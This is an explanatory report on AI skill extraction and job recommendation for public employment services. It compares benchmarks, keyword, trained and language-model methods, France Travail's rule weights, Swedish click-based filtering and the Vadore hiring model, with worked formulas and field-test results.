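Software with an F1 of 0.44 would match the average agreement between human annotators in Skill-XL, a benchmark that Decorte and colleagues created. Twelve AI specialists annotated 111 US adverts sentence by sentence, taking about half an hour for each advert. ESCO has many near-duplicates, such as "machine learning" and "utilise machine learning", so the researchers grouped equivalent skills and accepted any one from a group. To measure agreement, they gave some adverts to more than one annotator, then scored one person's list as if it were software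 output, using another's as the correct answers. Their own model scored 0.41 on a random sample of adverts and 0.40 on a more varied one.

The model's choices therefore matched an annotator's almost as closely as the annotators' choices matched one another's, but this does not show that the model is almost as good as a person. Two people may choose different skills for a sentence and both be right, while a model's extra skills may be wrong, and F1 penalises both kinds of difference equally. The annotators were also AI specialists, and people who know the occupations might have agreed more often or chosen different skills.

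Annotators disagree in other datasets too. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams matched job titles and predicted the skills that go with them. Reviewers changed 28% of the first judgements about job titles, most of which had been made by one annotator, and about a third of the judgements about skills in the test set. Without that review, teams would have lost points for disagreeing with that annotator's mistakes.

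### Keyword rules, trained models and large language models

Keyword rules match words in the text to words in a skill's name. They are quick and cheap to run, and a caseworker can see why the software listed a skill. But they would miss both "lead others" and "supervise staff" in the advert sentence about motivating employees, because it contains none of those words. They can also mistake one meaning of a word for another.

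Trained language models learn from pairs of sentences and skills. Training moves the number lists of correct pairs closer together and those of other pairs further apart. Decorte and colleagues used about 138,000 advert sentences written by a large language model, up to ten for each ESCO skill. Averaging a whole sentence into one list blurs the separate skills in a sentence such as "Responsible for diagnosing, repairing, and maintaining cars", which contains three. Their model instead compares the skill with each word and gives more weight to the most relevant words. Without this word-by-word comparison, the share of correct skills in the top five fell from 68% to 59% on one test set and from 81% to 74% on another.

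Large language models can choose from a list of candidates by following written instructions, without special training. The largest recent comparison of all three methods is a contest Veys and colleagues reported in November 2026. Teams ranked ESCO's skills for each query in five English datasets, four of which consisted of advert sentences. A large language model had graded the possible links between queries and skills from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (equivalent to the skill a human had chosen). The score, nDCG@100, gives more credit for higher-graded skills and for higher positions in the top 100, then divides the total by that of a perfect ranking.

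| System | nDCG@100 | Unrelated skills in the top 100 for an advert sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.23 | 79 |
| Two small trained models | 0.61 and 0.63 | 34–37 |
| Winner, which combined several larger models | 0.85 | 9 |

All of these systems except the keyword search found nearly all the best skills. They differed mainly in how many irrelevant skills they also listed. One mid-ranked system suggested "operate cutting equipment" for a computing project's "cut-over", and "computational fluid dynamics" for Microsoft Dynamics, a business program. Older tests largely missed such errors because they measured only how high the human-chosen skills ranked.

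The contest has weaknesses. A human expert checked 280 of the language model's grades blind, giving the same grade in 59% of cases and one within a single step in 90%. When they differed, the language model was usually more generous. Several leading entries used large language models too, so they may have scored well partly because they judge in a similar way to the grader. The organisers removed 61 of the 218 submissions because their rankings seemed to draw on answers that the rules barred entrants from using.

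Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Decorte and colleagues report that systems built on large language models had beaten earlier trained models at linking advert sentences to ESCO skills, and that their own small model then beat those systems on most measures. Saroglou and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, did much worse than a small trained model at marking the exact phrases that name skills, occupations and qualifications. Gemini's F1 was at most 0.25, against 0.54 for the small model. In the 2026 contest, a team that trained no models and used a Claude model to re-rank 200 candidates came 11th with 0.81, well above the small trained models.

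Cost is now the stronger argument for small models. The contest winner used at least 13.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 127 times as many as the better of the two small models. Decorte and colleagues ran their model on a machine costing $0.10 an hour, while an earlier system built on large language models needed one costing $4.09 an hour, plus fees for GPT-4. An employment service that processes millions of adverts could use a small model for most of them and send only the doubtful cases to a larger one. The contest does not show how much of the gap better training could close, because nobody entered a system as small as the trained models.

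### Scores by task and language

TalentCLEF, the contest that Gasco and colleagues described, ran again the following year, and *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Some TalentCLEF tasks use mean average precision (MAP), which averages the precision at each position where a correct item appears, first within each query and then across all queries. If a query has two correct items and a system ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.

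| Task | Language and data | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the exact phrase (Green benchmark, 2025 result) | English job descriptions | F1 | 0.54 |
| List the skills in an advert (Skill-XL, 2025) | English, US adverts | F1 | 0.41 |
| Find similar job titles (TalentCLEF 2025) | English | MAP | 0.56 |
| | Spanish | MAP | 0.53 |
| | German | MAP | 0.52 |
| | Chinese | MAP | 0.52 |
| Predict skills from a job title (TalentCLEF 2025) | English | MAP | 0.36 |
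| Predict skills from a job title (TalentCLEF 2026) | English | nDCG | 0.81 |
| Rank CVs for a vacancy (TalentCLEF 2026) | English, synthetic CVs | MAP | 0.71 |
| | Spanish, synthetic CVs | MAP | 0.72 |

Only the first two rows measure extraction from text. The 0.54 may be slightly too high, because Saroglou and colleagues chose and scored their best model on the same test set. For predicting skills, the organisers changed both the scoring method and the list of skills between the two years, so the rise from 0.36 to 0.81 does not measure progress. The CV task tests matching and uses artificial CVs, which are probably tidier than real ones.

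SkillSpan, an English benchmark published in 2022, marks where skill phrases begin and end but does not link them to a taxonomy. Researchers later linked the phrases in some of its sentences to ESCO, usually giving each phrase one link even when several would have been correct. Many newer tests still use those sentences.

English has by far the most test data. De Lange and colleagues tested several models on skill extraction in up to 28 languages, and the best reached a mean average precision of 0.17, compared with 0.06 for keyword search. On the English datasets alone, the best small model scored 0.47. The two tests used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone, but a service that works in Finnish or Greek should not expect the English scores.

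Annotated adverts in other languages are scarce and expensive to produce. Sun (2026), in *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction*, avoids the need for them by having a large language model write training sentences from ESCO's definitions. *Chinese-SkillSpan* (2026) describes a dataset of Chinese adverts that a large language model annotated first, after which experts decided the final annotations for each sentence. This saves work, but experts may accept suggested annotations they would not have chosen themselves, which would inflate the measured agreement between those experts and similar models.

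### Whose skills go missing

None of these extraction benchmarks uses jobseekers' CVs. Employers write adverts to list requirements, but people may leave skills out of a CV because they forget them, take them for granted or do not know the usual words for them. Software can therefore be equally accurate on the CVs of two people with the same skills and still produce unequal profiles.

Suppose Elena and another receptionist have the same ten skills, but his CV names eight of them and hers names four. Software with a recall of 75% finds six of his and three of hers. A benchmark would report the same recall for both because it compares the output with the text of each CV, even though the software has found 60% of his actual skills and only 30% of hers.

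Modest wording could widen the gap. If Elena added the staff rota, which her CV leaves out, she might write only that she "helped with" it, and a careful system would be right not to infer that she managed staff schedules. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* that a model which rewards assertive self-presentation may extract too few skills from cautious people and from those writing in a second language. They focus mainly on chatbots that interview jobseekers and decide what to ask next and when to stop. If a chatbot asks fewer follow-up questions after a short or hesitant answer, it will give less prompting to the people who most need it.

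They propose tests but have not run them. One is to replace the gendered words in an interview transcript, extract the skills again and compare the two lists. Another is to add stereotyped phrases to a neutral transcript and see whether the skills change. A service could test the effects of language and length in the same way, by rewriting a CV in simpler or less fluent language without changing the facts, or by shortening it without removing any skill. Any difference between the lists would then come from the wording.

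There seems to be no measured evidence that extraction errors differ between groups of jobseekers. Veys and colleagues say their contest tested ranking quality, not fairness, and that a system which does badly on adverts written in a particular style could have the same average score as one that does not. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) describes an experiment that varied gender, race and education in American CVs, but it measured match scores, which may change even if the extracted skills do not.

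The closest evidence concerns gendered job titles. Spanish and German often have separate masculine and feminine forms, such as *enfermero* and *enfermera* for a nurse. In TalentCLEF 2025, the organisers entered both forms and compared the resulting rankings of similar titles, using a measure that is 1 when the rankings are identical and gives most weight to the top positions. The two most accurate systems scored 0.98 and 0.97, and the weakest scored 0.78. One team translated every title into English, which removes most gender markings. Its rankings were identical for both forms, but its mean average precision (MAP) was 0.17, the lowest of any team. Another team's rankings were equally stable and its MAP was 0.47, so stable rankings do not require low accuracy.

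The 2026 contest changed the names and job titles on artificial CVs and left everything else the same. Scores on the same measure ranged from 0.70 to 0.99. The most accurate system was also the most stable. Gasco and colleagues suggest this may be because it turned each CV into a list of tasks and skills before ranking it. If so, extraction may reduce the influence of names. But the measure shows only that rankings changed, not whether women were ranked lower, and neither contest compared the skills extracted from the two versions of each CV.

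Foreign qualifications raise a different problem, because the software has to work out what level they are. The European Qualifications Framework sorts qualifications into eight levels, from basic schooling to doctorates. Saroglou and colleagues tried to link qualifications in English-language adverts to these levels, and their software's first choice was right in only 29% of sentences. Their reference list contains 814 English-language entries from countries in the framework, so the software would have to match a diploma from elsewhere to a similar entry on the list.

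People found the task hard too. The two annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When they chose different levels, the researchers recorded the lower one. This rule is consistent, but a model trained on the resulting labels could learn to undervalue unclear qualifications, and foreign certificates are more likely to be unclear. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with migrants' CVs.

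CVs often omit the skills people use in unpaid work, so the software cannot extract them. Someone who looked after a parent at home may have organised carers' shifts, managed medicines and dealt with insurers, but a CV that says "career break for family reasons" mentions none of this. Models trained on adverts may also miss skills in a fuller description, because adverts seldom use the words that people use about family life.

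Caseworkers could ask about such periods, and services could let jobseekers correct their own lists. Corrections would help people who notice what is missing, but confident jobseekers may be quicker to add skills than modest ones. A service that relies on corrections would therefore need to record who makes them and whether the gap between profiles narrows or grows.

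## How vacancies are scored for a jobseeker

A recommender system scores every vacancy and shows the jobseeker the ten or so with the highest scores. Services can add up points for each requirement the jobseeker meets, compare the jobseeker's clicks with other people's, or train a model on records of who found work where. These methods often rank very different vacancies highest.

### Adding up points

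France Travail's matching tool builds on WCC Elise, commercial software that several other employment services also use. France Travail sets a weight for each criterion, and *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.332 |
| Skills | 0.332 |
| Distance the jobseeker will travel | 0.100 |
| Lowest wage the jobseeker will accept (reservation wage) | 0.066 |
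| Diploma, working hours, driving licence, languages, years of experience | 0.033 each |
| Type and length of contract | 0.003 |

For each criterion, the software compares the jobseeker's record with the vacancy and gives a sub-score between 0 (no fit) and 1 (complete fit). The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.332 × occupation + 0.332 × skills + 0.1 × distance + … + 0.003 × contract.

The weights add up to 0.998, presumably because of rounding, so a perfect fit scores 0.998. Suppose a hotel needs a receptionist with four particular skills and Elena's profile lists two of them. If everything else fits, the vacancy scores 0.998 − 0.5 × 0.332 = 0.832. A clinic's front-desk job belongs to another occupation, but Elena has every skill it requires and everything else fits, so it scores 0.998 − 0.332 = 0.666. The hotel job would get the same score if she had none of the four skills.

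Each skill missing from Elena's profile lowers the hotel job's score by 0.083, more than a wage below her minimum would, so mistakes in skill extraction matter a good deal. The type of contract hardly matters, since a temporary job loses only 0.003 if she wants a permanent one. Distance can lower a score by at most 0.1, so an otherwise perfect job at the other end of France would score 0.898 and rank above the local hotel job.

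France Travail's live system avoids some of these results. It uses the same weights, but its sub-scores change more gradually and it excludes some vacancies outright, for example when the location fits badly. Bied and colleagues did not know its exact formula and tested a simplified version, which was easier to interpret and always produced ten recommendations. When they tried the live score in 2023, it returned no vacancies for 15.4% of jobseekers and fewer than ten for 49%. Results for the simplified version are therefore only a rough guide to the live system's performance.

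Rules can score new jobseekers and new vacancies from the first day, and a caseworker can see which criterion lowered a score. But the service sets the weights by judgement, and the method does not check whether high-scoring vacancies lead to jobs.

### Learning from clicks

Collaborative filtering uses only people's behaviour, not the content of CVs and adverts. *Job Recommender Systems* (de Ruijt and Bhulai, 2021), a review of 87 studies, contrasts it with content-based methods, which compare the text of a profile with that of a vacancy. Many systems combine the two, and the choice depends heavily on whether the developers have click data.

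Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, built a collaborative filter for Platsbanken, the job board of Sweden's public employment service. They started from a table with a row for each jobseeker and a column for each vacancy, where each cell holds the number of times that jobseeker clicked on that vacancy. The algorithm uses this table to give every jobseeker and every vacancy a list of 128 numbers. To score a vacancy for a jobseeker, it multiplies their two lists position by position and adds the results.

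Lists of two numbers are enough to show the calculation. If Elena's list is (2, 1) and a hotel vacancy's is (0.4, 0.1), the vacancy's score is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.9. A clinic vacancy with (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.8, and a lorry-driving job with (0, 0.1) scores 0.1.

Training looks for the lists that make this total as small as possible:

sum over all cells of C × (P − score)² + λ × (sum of all the squared list numbers).

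P is 1 if the person clicked on the vacancy and 0 if not. C measures confidence in P and rises with the number of clicks. C is low when there are no clicks, because the person may have disliked the vacancy or never seen it. The last term, with λ set at 0.01, discourages large numbers, which would let the model fit accidental clicks too closely. The computer improves the jobseekers' lists while holding the vacancies' lists fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

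If people who click on hotel reception jobs also click on clinic reception jobs, the two kinds of vacancy end up with similar lists of 128 numbers, though nobody decides what each number means. Elena would then see the clinic job near the top, although the French rules would take a third off its score because it is in a different occupation.

The Swedish researchers used clicks alone partly because lawyers usually interpret data protection law as barring the service from using register data on people's previous jobs or demographics for everyday recommendations. The system covers only users who clicked on at least three vacancies in the previous 30 days, so Elena would get no recommendations when she first registered, and neither would someone whose counsellor does all the searching. The system also cannot recommend a vacancy that nobody has clicked on yet.

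### Learning from hires

A research team working with France Travail built Vadore, a model that learns from past hires. Its data come from the Rhône-Alpes region and cover more than 1.1 million search sessions, 516,776 vacancies and 75,744 hires. At least 85% of the vacancies therefore have no recorded hire. Caseworkers recorded some of the hires. The researchers added others that employers had declared to the authorities, if they could link them to a vacancy on the service's site.

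Vadore contains two neural networks, which are chains of simple calculations whose internal weights training adjusts. One network, φ, turns the jobseeker's record x into a list of 872 numbers. The other, ψ, does the same for the vacancy y. The inputs include nearly everything the rules use, plus the jobseeker's age, sex, children and past applications, and the advert's text, the firm's size and the number of applications the vacancy has received. A grid of weights called the affinity matrix, A, combines the two lists:

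S(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀ A ψ(y) = sum over all k and l of φₖ(x) × Aₖₗ × ψₗ(y).

Suppose the lists have only two numbers, (2, 1) for the jobseeker and (1, 3) for the vacancy, and the rows of A are (0.5, 0) and (0.2, 1). The four products are 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, 2 × 0 × 3 = 0, 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, so the score is 4.2. The matrix allows any feature of the jobseeker to count for or against any feature of the vacancy, whereas collaborative filtering multiplies only numbers in the same position.

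The MUSE model, described in *Toward Job Recommendation for All* (Bied, Nathan and colleagues, 2023), adds up scores from separate blocks for geography, skills and everything else. The geography block describes each place by how close it is to a set of points on a map, so it can learn that ten kilometres is a greater obstacle in one area than in another, perhaps because of traffic or poor public transport.

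The skills block uses a yes-or-no list of about 12,300 skills. The system automatically credits jobseekers with the skills that experts associate with their target occupation. This would help Elena, whose CV leaves out a lot, but it would also make all receptionists look rather alike.

### Training on pairs of vacancies

To train the model, the researchers compare a vacancy that a jobseeker filled, y⁺, with another that was open in the same week, y⁻. The triplet loss, so called because it involves one person and two vacancies, is

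loss = max(0, S(x, y⁻) − S(x, y⁺) + η),

where η is a margin that the researchers choose. The loss is zero only if the filled vacancy scores at least η more than the other one. With a margin of 1, a filled vacancy on 4.2 and another on 2.9 give no loss. If the other vacancy scores 3.8, the loss is 3.8 − 4.2 + 1 = 0.6, and training adjusts the networks and the matrix to reduce it. Both papers print the two scores in the opposite order, which would train the model to do the reverse, but the 2026 text describes the version given here.

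All these comparisons are between vacancies for the same person. If every one of Elena's scores rose by ten, the loss would not change. The scores can rank vacancies for her, but they cannot show whether she has better prospects than Tomas. To turn a score into a probability, Bied and colleagues fitted a curve to 79,097 past applications, of which 3,469 led to a hire:

chance of a hire after applying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.113 − 0.061 × S)).

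A score of 0 corresponds to a chance of 1.6%, and a score of 22 to 5.9%. The curve converts a given score to the same chance for everyone, although the training does not guarantee that scores are comparable between people. The researchers expect the resulting error in the probabilities to be small.

The choice of y⁻, the negative example, affects what the model learns. The researchers drew these vacancies at random from those open in the same week. Most are easy to reject, such as a forklift job 80 kilometres away, and do little to help the model learn which of two reception jobs suits Elena better. Some may be suitable, because she might have got the job if she had applied. For the geography block, the 2023 team chose vacancies farther away than the job the person took.

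The fast model first picks the 1,000 highest-scoring vacancies for each jobseeker. In a second stage, another network re-scores them using details that would take too long to calculate for every vacancy, such as the exact distance and the fit between the wage offered and the wage wanted. Its negative examples come from the same 1,000 vacancies, which makes the comparisons harder. A third version also learns from applications. The 2023 data had about five times as many applications as hires, though around 80% of jobseekers had no recorded application.

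### Recall@k and the published results

Developers usually test such models on past hires that they kept out of the training data. Recall@k is the share of people hired whose actual job was among the system's top k recommendations:

recall@k = hired people whose job was in their top k ÷ all hired people in the test.

A typical test week in the 2023 study had about 400,000 jobseekers, 70,000 adverts and 1,400 recorded hires. If the model placed 420 of those 1,400 jobs in the top ten recommendations for the person hired, recall@10 would be 30%. Recommending adverts at random would give about 0.014%.

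Bied and colleagues compared their model with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and had won a job-recommendation contest in 2017.

| Model | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@100 | Recall@1,000 | Seconds per jobseeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage only | 22.9% | 31.6% | 53.8% | 82.1% | 0.0004 |
| With second stage | 28.3% | 38.0% | 61.7% | – | 0.018 |
| With second stage and applications | 30.1% | 40.2% | 63.2% | – | 0.02 |
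| XGBoost | 26.8% | 35.6% | 58.9% | 86.5% | 1.4 |

The full model was three to five points more accurate than XGBoost and much faster. At these rates, one machine could produce recommendations for a million jobseekers in under six hours with the full model, compared with about 16 days with XGBoost.

The French rules do much worse on this measure, with a recall@100 of about 5% in the 2026 paper, against about 57.5% for the neural network. *Designing labor market recommender systems* (Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues, 2021) had already reported 57% for an early version of the network. When the researchers kept the rules' criteria but chose the weights that best predicted hires, recall@100 stayed below 20%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the network's extra information and more flexible model. The test also probably favoured the rules, because the service was already recommending vacancies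 with a similar formula, and some of the hires must have come from those recommendations.

The 2023 team also ran the fast first stage with one block at a time, and then with each block removed.

| Block | Recall@100 with this block alone | Recall@100 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 15.4% | 40.0% |
| Skills | 4.8% | 52.0% |
| Everything else | 34.8% | 47.3% |
| All three together | 53.8% | – |

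Removing geography lowers the model's performance by about 14 points and removing skills lowers it by less than two, yet the rules give skills more than three times the weight of distance. This suggests that distance should get more than a tenth of the weight if the aim is to predict where people will find work. Skills may still matter for getting hired, because the "everything else" block contains a summary of the same skills and occupation already reveals many of them.

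Results from one dataset may not carry over to another. On data from Xing, a German professional network, DropoutNet, which combines profiles with past behaviour, reached a recall@100 of 41.2% for users with many past clicks, bookmarks and replies, against 24.9% for the French model. For new users, the French model did slightly better (24.0% against 23.1%). The French hiring records contain too little history per person for DropoutNet's approach, because over 96% of the people who found work have only one recorded hire.

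Researchers also define recall in different ways. Nathan, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *JoLA*, used applications from the American site CareerBuilder and measured the share of each person's applications that appeared in the top ten. Their basic model scored 0.32. For the same recommendations, the share of people with at least one application in their top ten was 0.55. The two measures are equal only when each person has a single job to find, as in most of the French data. Versions of the model that spread recommendations over more vacancies had a recall@10 of 0.25 to 0.28. A lower recall may therefore result from a deliberate choice to spread recommendations, since usually only one person can fill each job.

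### Why past hires are an imperfect target

A hire outside the top ten counts as a failure, but the recommendations may still have been good. Suppose Elena took a hotel job that a friend told her about, and researchers later used old records to produce the list the model would have given her. The list contains three reception jobs that she would have got if she had applied, but the model ranks the hotel job 14th, so her recall@10 is zero. It would still be zero if the list included an almost identical job at the hotel next door. A hire inside the top ten would not prove that the list was useful either, because she found the job without it.

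The records also leave out most jobseekers. In a typical French test week, about one in 300 has a recorded hire. People who stay unemployed for long periods provide no successful matches for the model to learn from, and recall doesn't measure how well it would serve them. The records also miss jobs found elsewhere. Bied and colleagues cite an estimate that the service's site carried 60% of all French vacancies in 2010.

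Even a complete record would show only which jobs people took. Elena might have taken a job because her benefit was running out and left it a month later, and the model would still learn to treat that match as a success. If employers in a region seldom hire older women for hotel reception, the model will also learn to rank those jobs lower for her.

### How far the methods disagree

Bied and colleagues compared the rules with the learned model for 60,299 jobseekers in transport and logistics, using 18,873 vacancies from five weeks in late 2019. The vacancy that the learned model ranked first came 2,027th on average under the rules. The median was 381st, about the top 2%, but the rules placed the vacancy near the bottom for some jobseekers, which raised the average. The disagreement was larger in the other direction, with the vacancy that the rules ranked first coming 4,403rd on average under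 the learned model and 3,093rd at the median.

For the typical jobseeker, the correlation between the rules' ranking of vacancies and the learned model's ranking was 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The rules' top-ranked vacancy had a median score of 0.98 on the rules' scale, so many jobseekers had a vacancy that met nearly all their criteria. The learned model's top-ranked vacancy scored only 0.46 on that scale, but its estimated chance of leading to a hire was 6%, compared with 2% for the rules' top-ranked vacancy.

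These figures cover one sector, and the 6% and 2% come from the learned model itself, so they are not independent evidence that its choices are better. The two rankings also differed widely in the 2023 paper, with the model's first choice in the rules' top ten for about 15% of jobseekers and outside their top 100 for about 64%. The model's list can easily look wrong to someone who has just filled in a form about the job they want. The rules may recommend that job even when the jobseeker has little chance of getting it. The French team later tested both kinds of list, and mixtures of them, with real jobseekers.

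### Graph networks and language models

Newer systems try to combine the text of a CV with coded facts about the person. *OKRA* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2025) does this with a graph neural network, which works on a web of linked facts. Elena might be linked to a skill, the skill to an occupation, and the occupation to a vacancy at the clinic. For each pair of candidate and vacancy, OKRA collects a small part of this web by following random paths of up to seven steps. It represents each item in that part as a list of numbers and updates each list using the lists of linked items.

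A small language model converts the CV and the advert into numbers, but because of hardware limits it processes only the first 96 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. Experience described further down a CV is left out unless the coded data also include it.

OKRA then calculates one score from the candidate's side and one from the employer's, and combines them using the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Scores of 80 and 20 give 2 × 80 × 20 ÷ 100 = 32, whereas their ordinary average is 50. The harmonic mean gives the lower score more weight because a job the candidate would love is no use to her if the employer will not consider her. The formula works as intended only when both scores are positive, but OKRA's scale runs from −100 to 100. The system can also show which facts raised or lowered a score, which the French neural network does not do by itself.

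The researchers tested OKRA on a company's private recruitment data and on data from Zhaopin, a Chinese job site. It ranked vacancies substantially better than six other methods on nDCG, the ranking measure from the skill-extraction contest. The other methods used only the text, while OKRA also used the coded data, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information. All the models did worse for people and employers in rural areas. Unlike the French records, the private data include candidates whom recruiters considered and rejected, and these rejections are better negative examples than random vacancies.

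OKRA's score cannot be compared with the French recall figures because OKRA was tested on pairs with known outcomes plus some random pairs, a much easier task than finding one job among 70,000.

A large language model could read the whole CV and the whole advert, but not for all 28 billion pairs in the French test week. A service could use a fast model to choose 100 vacancies for each jobseeker and then use the language model to reorder only those, much as the teams in the skill-extraction contest did. That would still leave 40 million pairs a week. If each pair took three seconds, as classifying one advert did in Cedefop and Eurostat's pilot, the service would need about 200 machines to keep up.

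The fast French model put the right job in the top ten for 22.9% of people who were hired and in the top 100 for 53.8%. A perfect reordering of those 100 would more than double recall@10, to 53.8%, but could not raise it further because the other right jobs are not on the list. The French second stage, working on a longer list of 1,000, reached 30.1%.

The TalentCLEF 2026 systems ranked CVs for an employer rather than jobs for a jobseeker, so their results do not show how much of this gain a language model would achieve.

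## What the ranking should aim for

The French rules favour jobs that Elena says she wants, while Vadore favours jobs that people like her have got. The Vadore research team's website, *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, describes this as a choice between "a job I like" and "a job I can get". Bied and colleagues argue that a service should not aim for either alone, and that clicks, applications and hires are each an incomplete guide to what benefits a jobseeker.

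A click takes almost no effort and may show only curiosity, but most job recommenders try to maximise the chance of one, according to *A bilateral heterogeneous graph model for interpretable job recommendation*. An application takes more effort, so it shows that the person thought the job worth trying for. It doesn't show how much better off she would be in the job, or whether she had a realistic chance of getting it. A hire shows that she applied and the employer chose her, but the job may be only slightly better than continuing to search.

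### From the decision to apply to a ranking

Bied and colleagues start from a model of job search in which Elena looks at one vacancy at a time and decides whether to apply. Applying takes time, and being rejected is unpleasant. If p is the chance that an application succeeds, then

expected gain from applying = p × (value of the job − value of searching on) − (1 − p) × cost of rejection − cost of applying.

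She applies if the expected gain is above zero. The job therefore has to be worth at least

minimum value = value of searching on − cost of rejection + (cost of applying + cost of rejection) ÷ p.

Suppose that continuing to search is worth 10 points to a jobseeker, and that applying and being rejected each take away 0.1 points. If she has a 5% chance of success, the job must be worth at least 10 − 0.1 + 0.2/0.05 = 13.9 points for applying to be worthwhile. With a 2% chance it must be worth at least 19.9, because she would expect many more failed applications for each success.

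The surplus is the value of the job minus this minimum. Multiplying the surplus by p gives the expected gain in the first formula, so Elena applies whenever the surplus is positive. The service can't observe the surplus exactly, because some of her tastes are not in her file. She may dislike one hotel because she once worked for its manager. The model therefore splits the surplus into an average part, Δ, and a random part for these unknown tastes. The random part follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose width is σ. The chance that she applies, a, is then

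a = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

The value to Elena of seeing a vacancy is p times her average surplus, where the surplus counts as zero whenever she wouldn't apply. If Δ rises by a small amount, Elena gains that amount only if she applies, which happens with probability a, so her average surplus rises at the rate a. Her average surplus is also close to zero when Δ is very low, so it equals σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), where log is the natural logarithm.

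The formula for a also gives 1 − a = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(Δ/σ)), so log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) equals −log(1 − a). Since σ is the same for every vacancy, it does not affect the order, and the ranking becomes

index = p × [−log(1 − a)].

A service can estimate p and a from its records of applications and hires, so it doesn't need to measure how much Elena would enjoy each job.

Here are two hypothetical vacancies for Elena:

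| | Hotel reception | Clinic front desk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an application succeeds, p | 0.02 | 0.0525 |
| Chance that she applies, a | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected hires, p × a | 0.0100 | 0.0105 |
| −log(1 − a) | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| Index | 0.0139 | 0.0117 |

Ranking by expected hires puts the clinic first, while the index puts the hotel first. The two jobs are almost equally likely to lead to a hire, but Elena would gain more on average from the hotel job. Her average surplus when she applies, in units of σ, is −log(1 − a) ÷ a, which is 1.39 for the hotel and 1.12 for the clinic.

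Ranking by applications would also put the hotel first here, but it doesn't take p into account. If the hotel's p were 0.01 and a were still 0.5, its index would fall to 0.0069, well below the clinic's, but ranking by applications would still put the hotel first.

The index and expected hires produce nearly the same ranking when applications are rare. For small a, −log(1 − a) is approximately a + a²/2, so the index is approximately expected hires, p × a, multiplied by 1 + a/2. When a is 0.5, the exact index is 39% higher than expected hires. When a is 0.005, it is about 0.25% higher, a difference that could reverse the order of two vacancies only if their expected hires were almost equal. Jobseekers in the French tests applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, so Bied and colleagues regard expected hires as a good practical target. They are more wary of ranking by applications,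 because its errors could grow if recommendations prompted many more applications.

This result depends partly on the assumption that tastes follow a logistic distribution. Under that assumption, an applicant's average surplus is only about 0.4% higher when a is 1% than when a is 0.2%. If tastes followed a normal distribution, the surplus would be about 16% higher, and the two rankings would differ more often. The field tests do not show which distribution is right.

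### The two field tests

The team ran both tests with France Travail in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. Each jobseeker received one email with a link to a survey. Those who agreed to take part saw ten vacancies chosen by an algorithm that the researchers had assigned to them at random. They rated some of the vacancies out of ten, and could click through to any advert and apply.

In March 2022, the team invited 102,314 jobseekers to take part in the test, and 18,947 did. The test compared five lists of vacancies. One was ranked by the rules and another by Vadore's hiring predictions. Each of the other three started with vacancies that ranked high on either list, kept the quarter, half or three quarters with the highest predicted chance of hiring, and ordered those by the rules.

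Participants clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies in the rule-based list and applied to about 0.45%. The mixture that kept the best half had the highest ratings and about 15% more clicks than the rule-based list. Bied and colleagues take this as evidence that jobseekers care about both how well a job suits them and their chance of getting it. The evidence for mixing is weaker than the evidence against using the rules alone, because the mixture's click rate was only 0.18 percentage points higher than the pure hiring list's, less than the standard error of such a comparison (about 0.2). The gains in applications were too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

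The team then built two new models. One predicts applications instead of hires. The other, a revised version of Vadore, still predicts hires but also uses the application model's score and the separate criteria from the rules. The team invited 150,000 jobseekers to the second test in June 2023, and 30,973 took part. The six lists in this test came from the rules, the original Vadore, the revised Vadore, the application model, XGBoost, and an equal mix of the revised Vadore and the rules.

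The table shows how much higher each list scored than the rule-based list in the same test.

| List | Rating out of 10 | Clicks (percentage points) | Applications (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2022** | | | |
| Original Vadore | +0.15 | +0.46 | +0.073 |
| Mixture, best quarter | +0.21 | +0.43 | +0.053 |
| Mixture, best half | +0.24 | +0.64 | +0.065 |
| Mixture, best three quarters | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.038 |
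| **June 2023** | | | |
| Original Vadore | +0.30 | +0.75 | +0.086 |
| XGBoost | +0.40 | +1.00 | +0.221 |
| Mixture with revised Vadore | +0.58 | +1.14 | +0.219 |
| Revised Vadore | +0.64 | +1.17 | +0.285 |
| Application model | +0.80 | +1.28 | +0.378 |

In 2023, participants applied to about 0.31% of the vacancies in the rule-based list. The revised Vadore and the application model roughly doubled this, to about 0.60% and 0.69%. The paper also gives a figure of 0.15% for the rule-based list, but 0.31% is consistent with its total of 1,752 applications to 309,730 recommended vacancies. The original Vadore, which aimed only at hires, did not clearly raise applications in either test.

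The second test also showed that a design can reduce clicks without reducing applications. Some participants saw extra information with their list, such as the algorithm's scores or an explanation of how it worked. Among people who received the revised Vadore list, those who saw this information had a click rate about 0.85 percentage points lower but applied at about the same rate. They may have needed to open fewer adverts to decide. A service that chose its design by clicks would have dropped the extra information.

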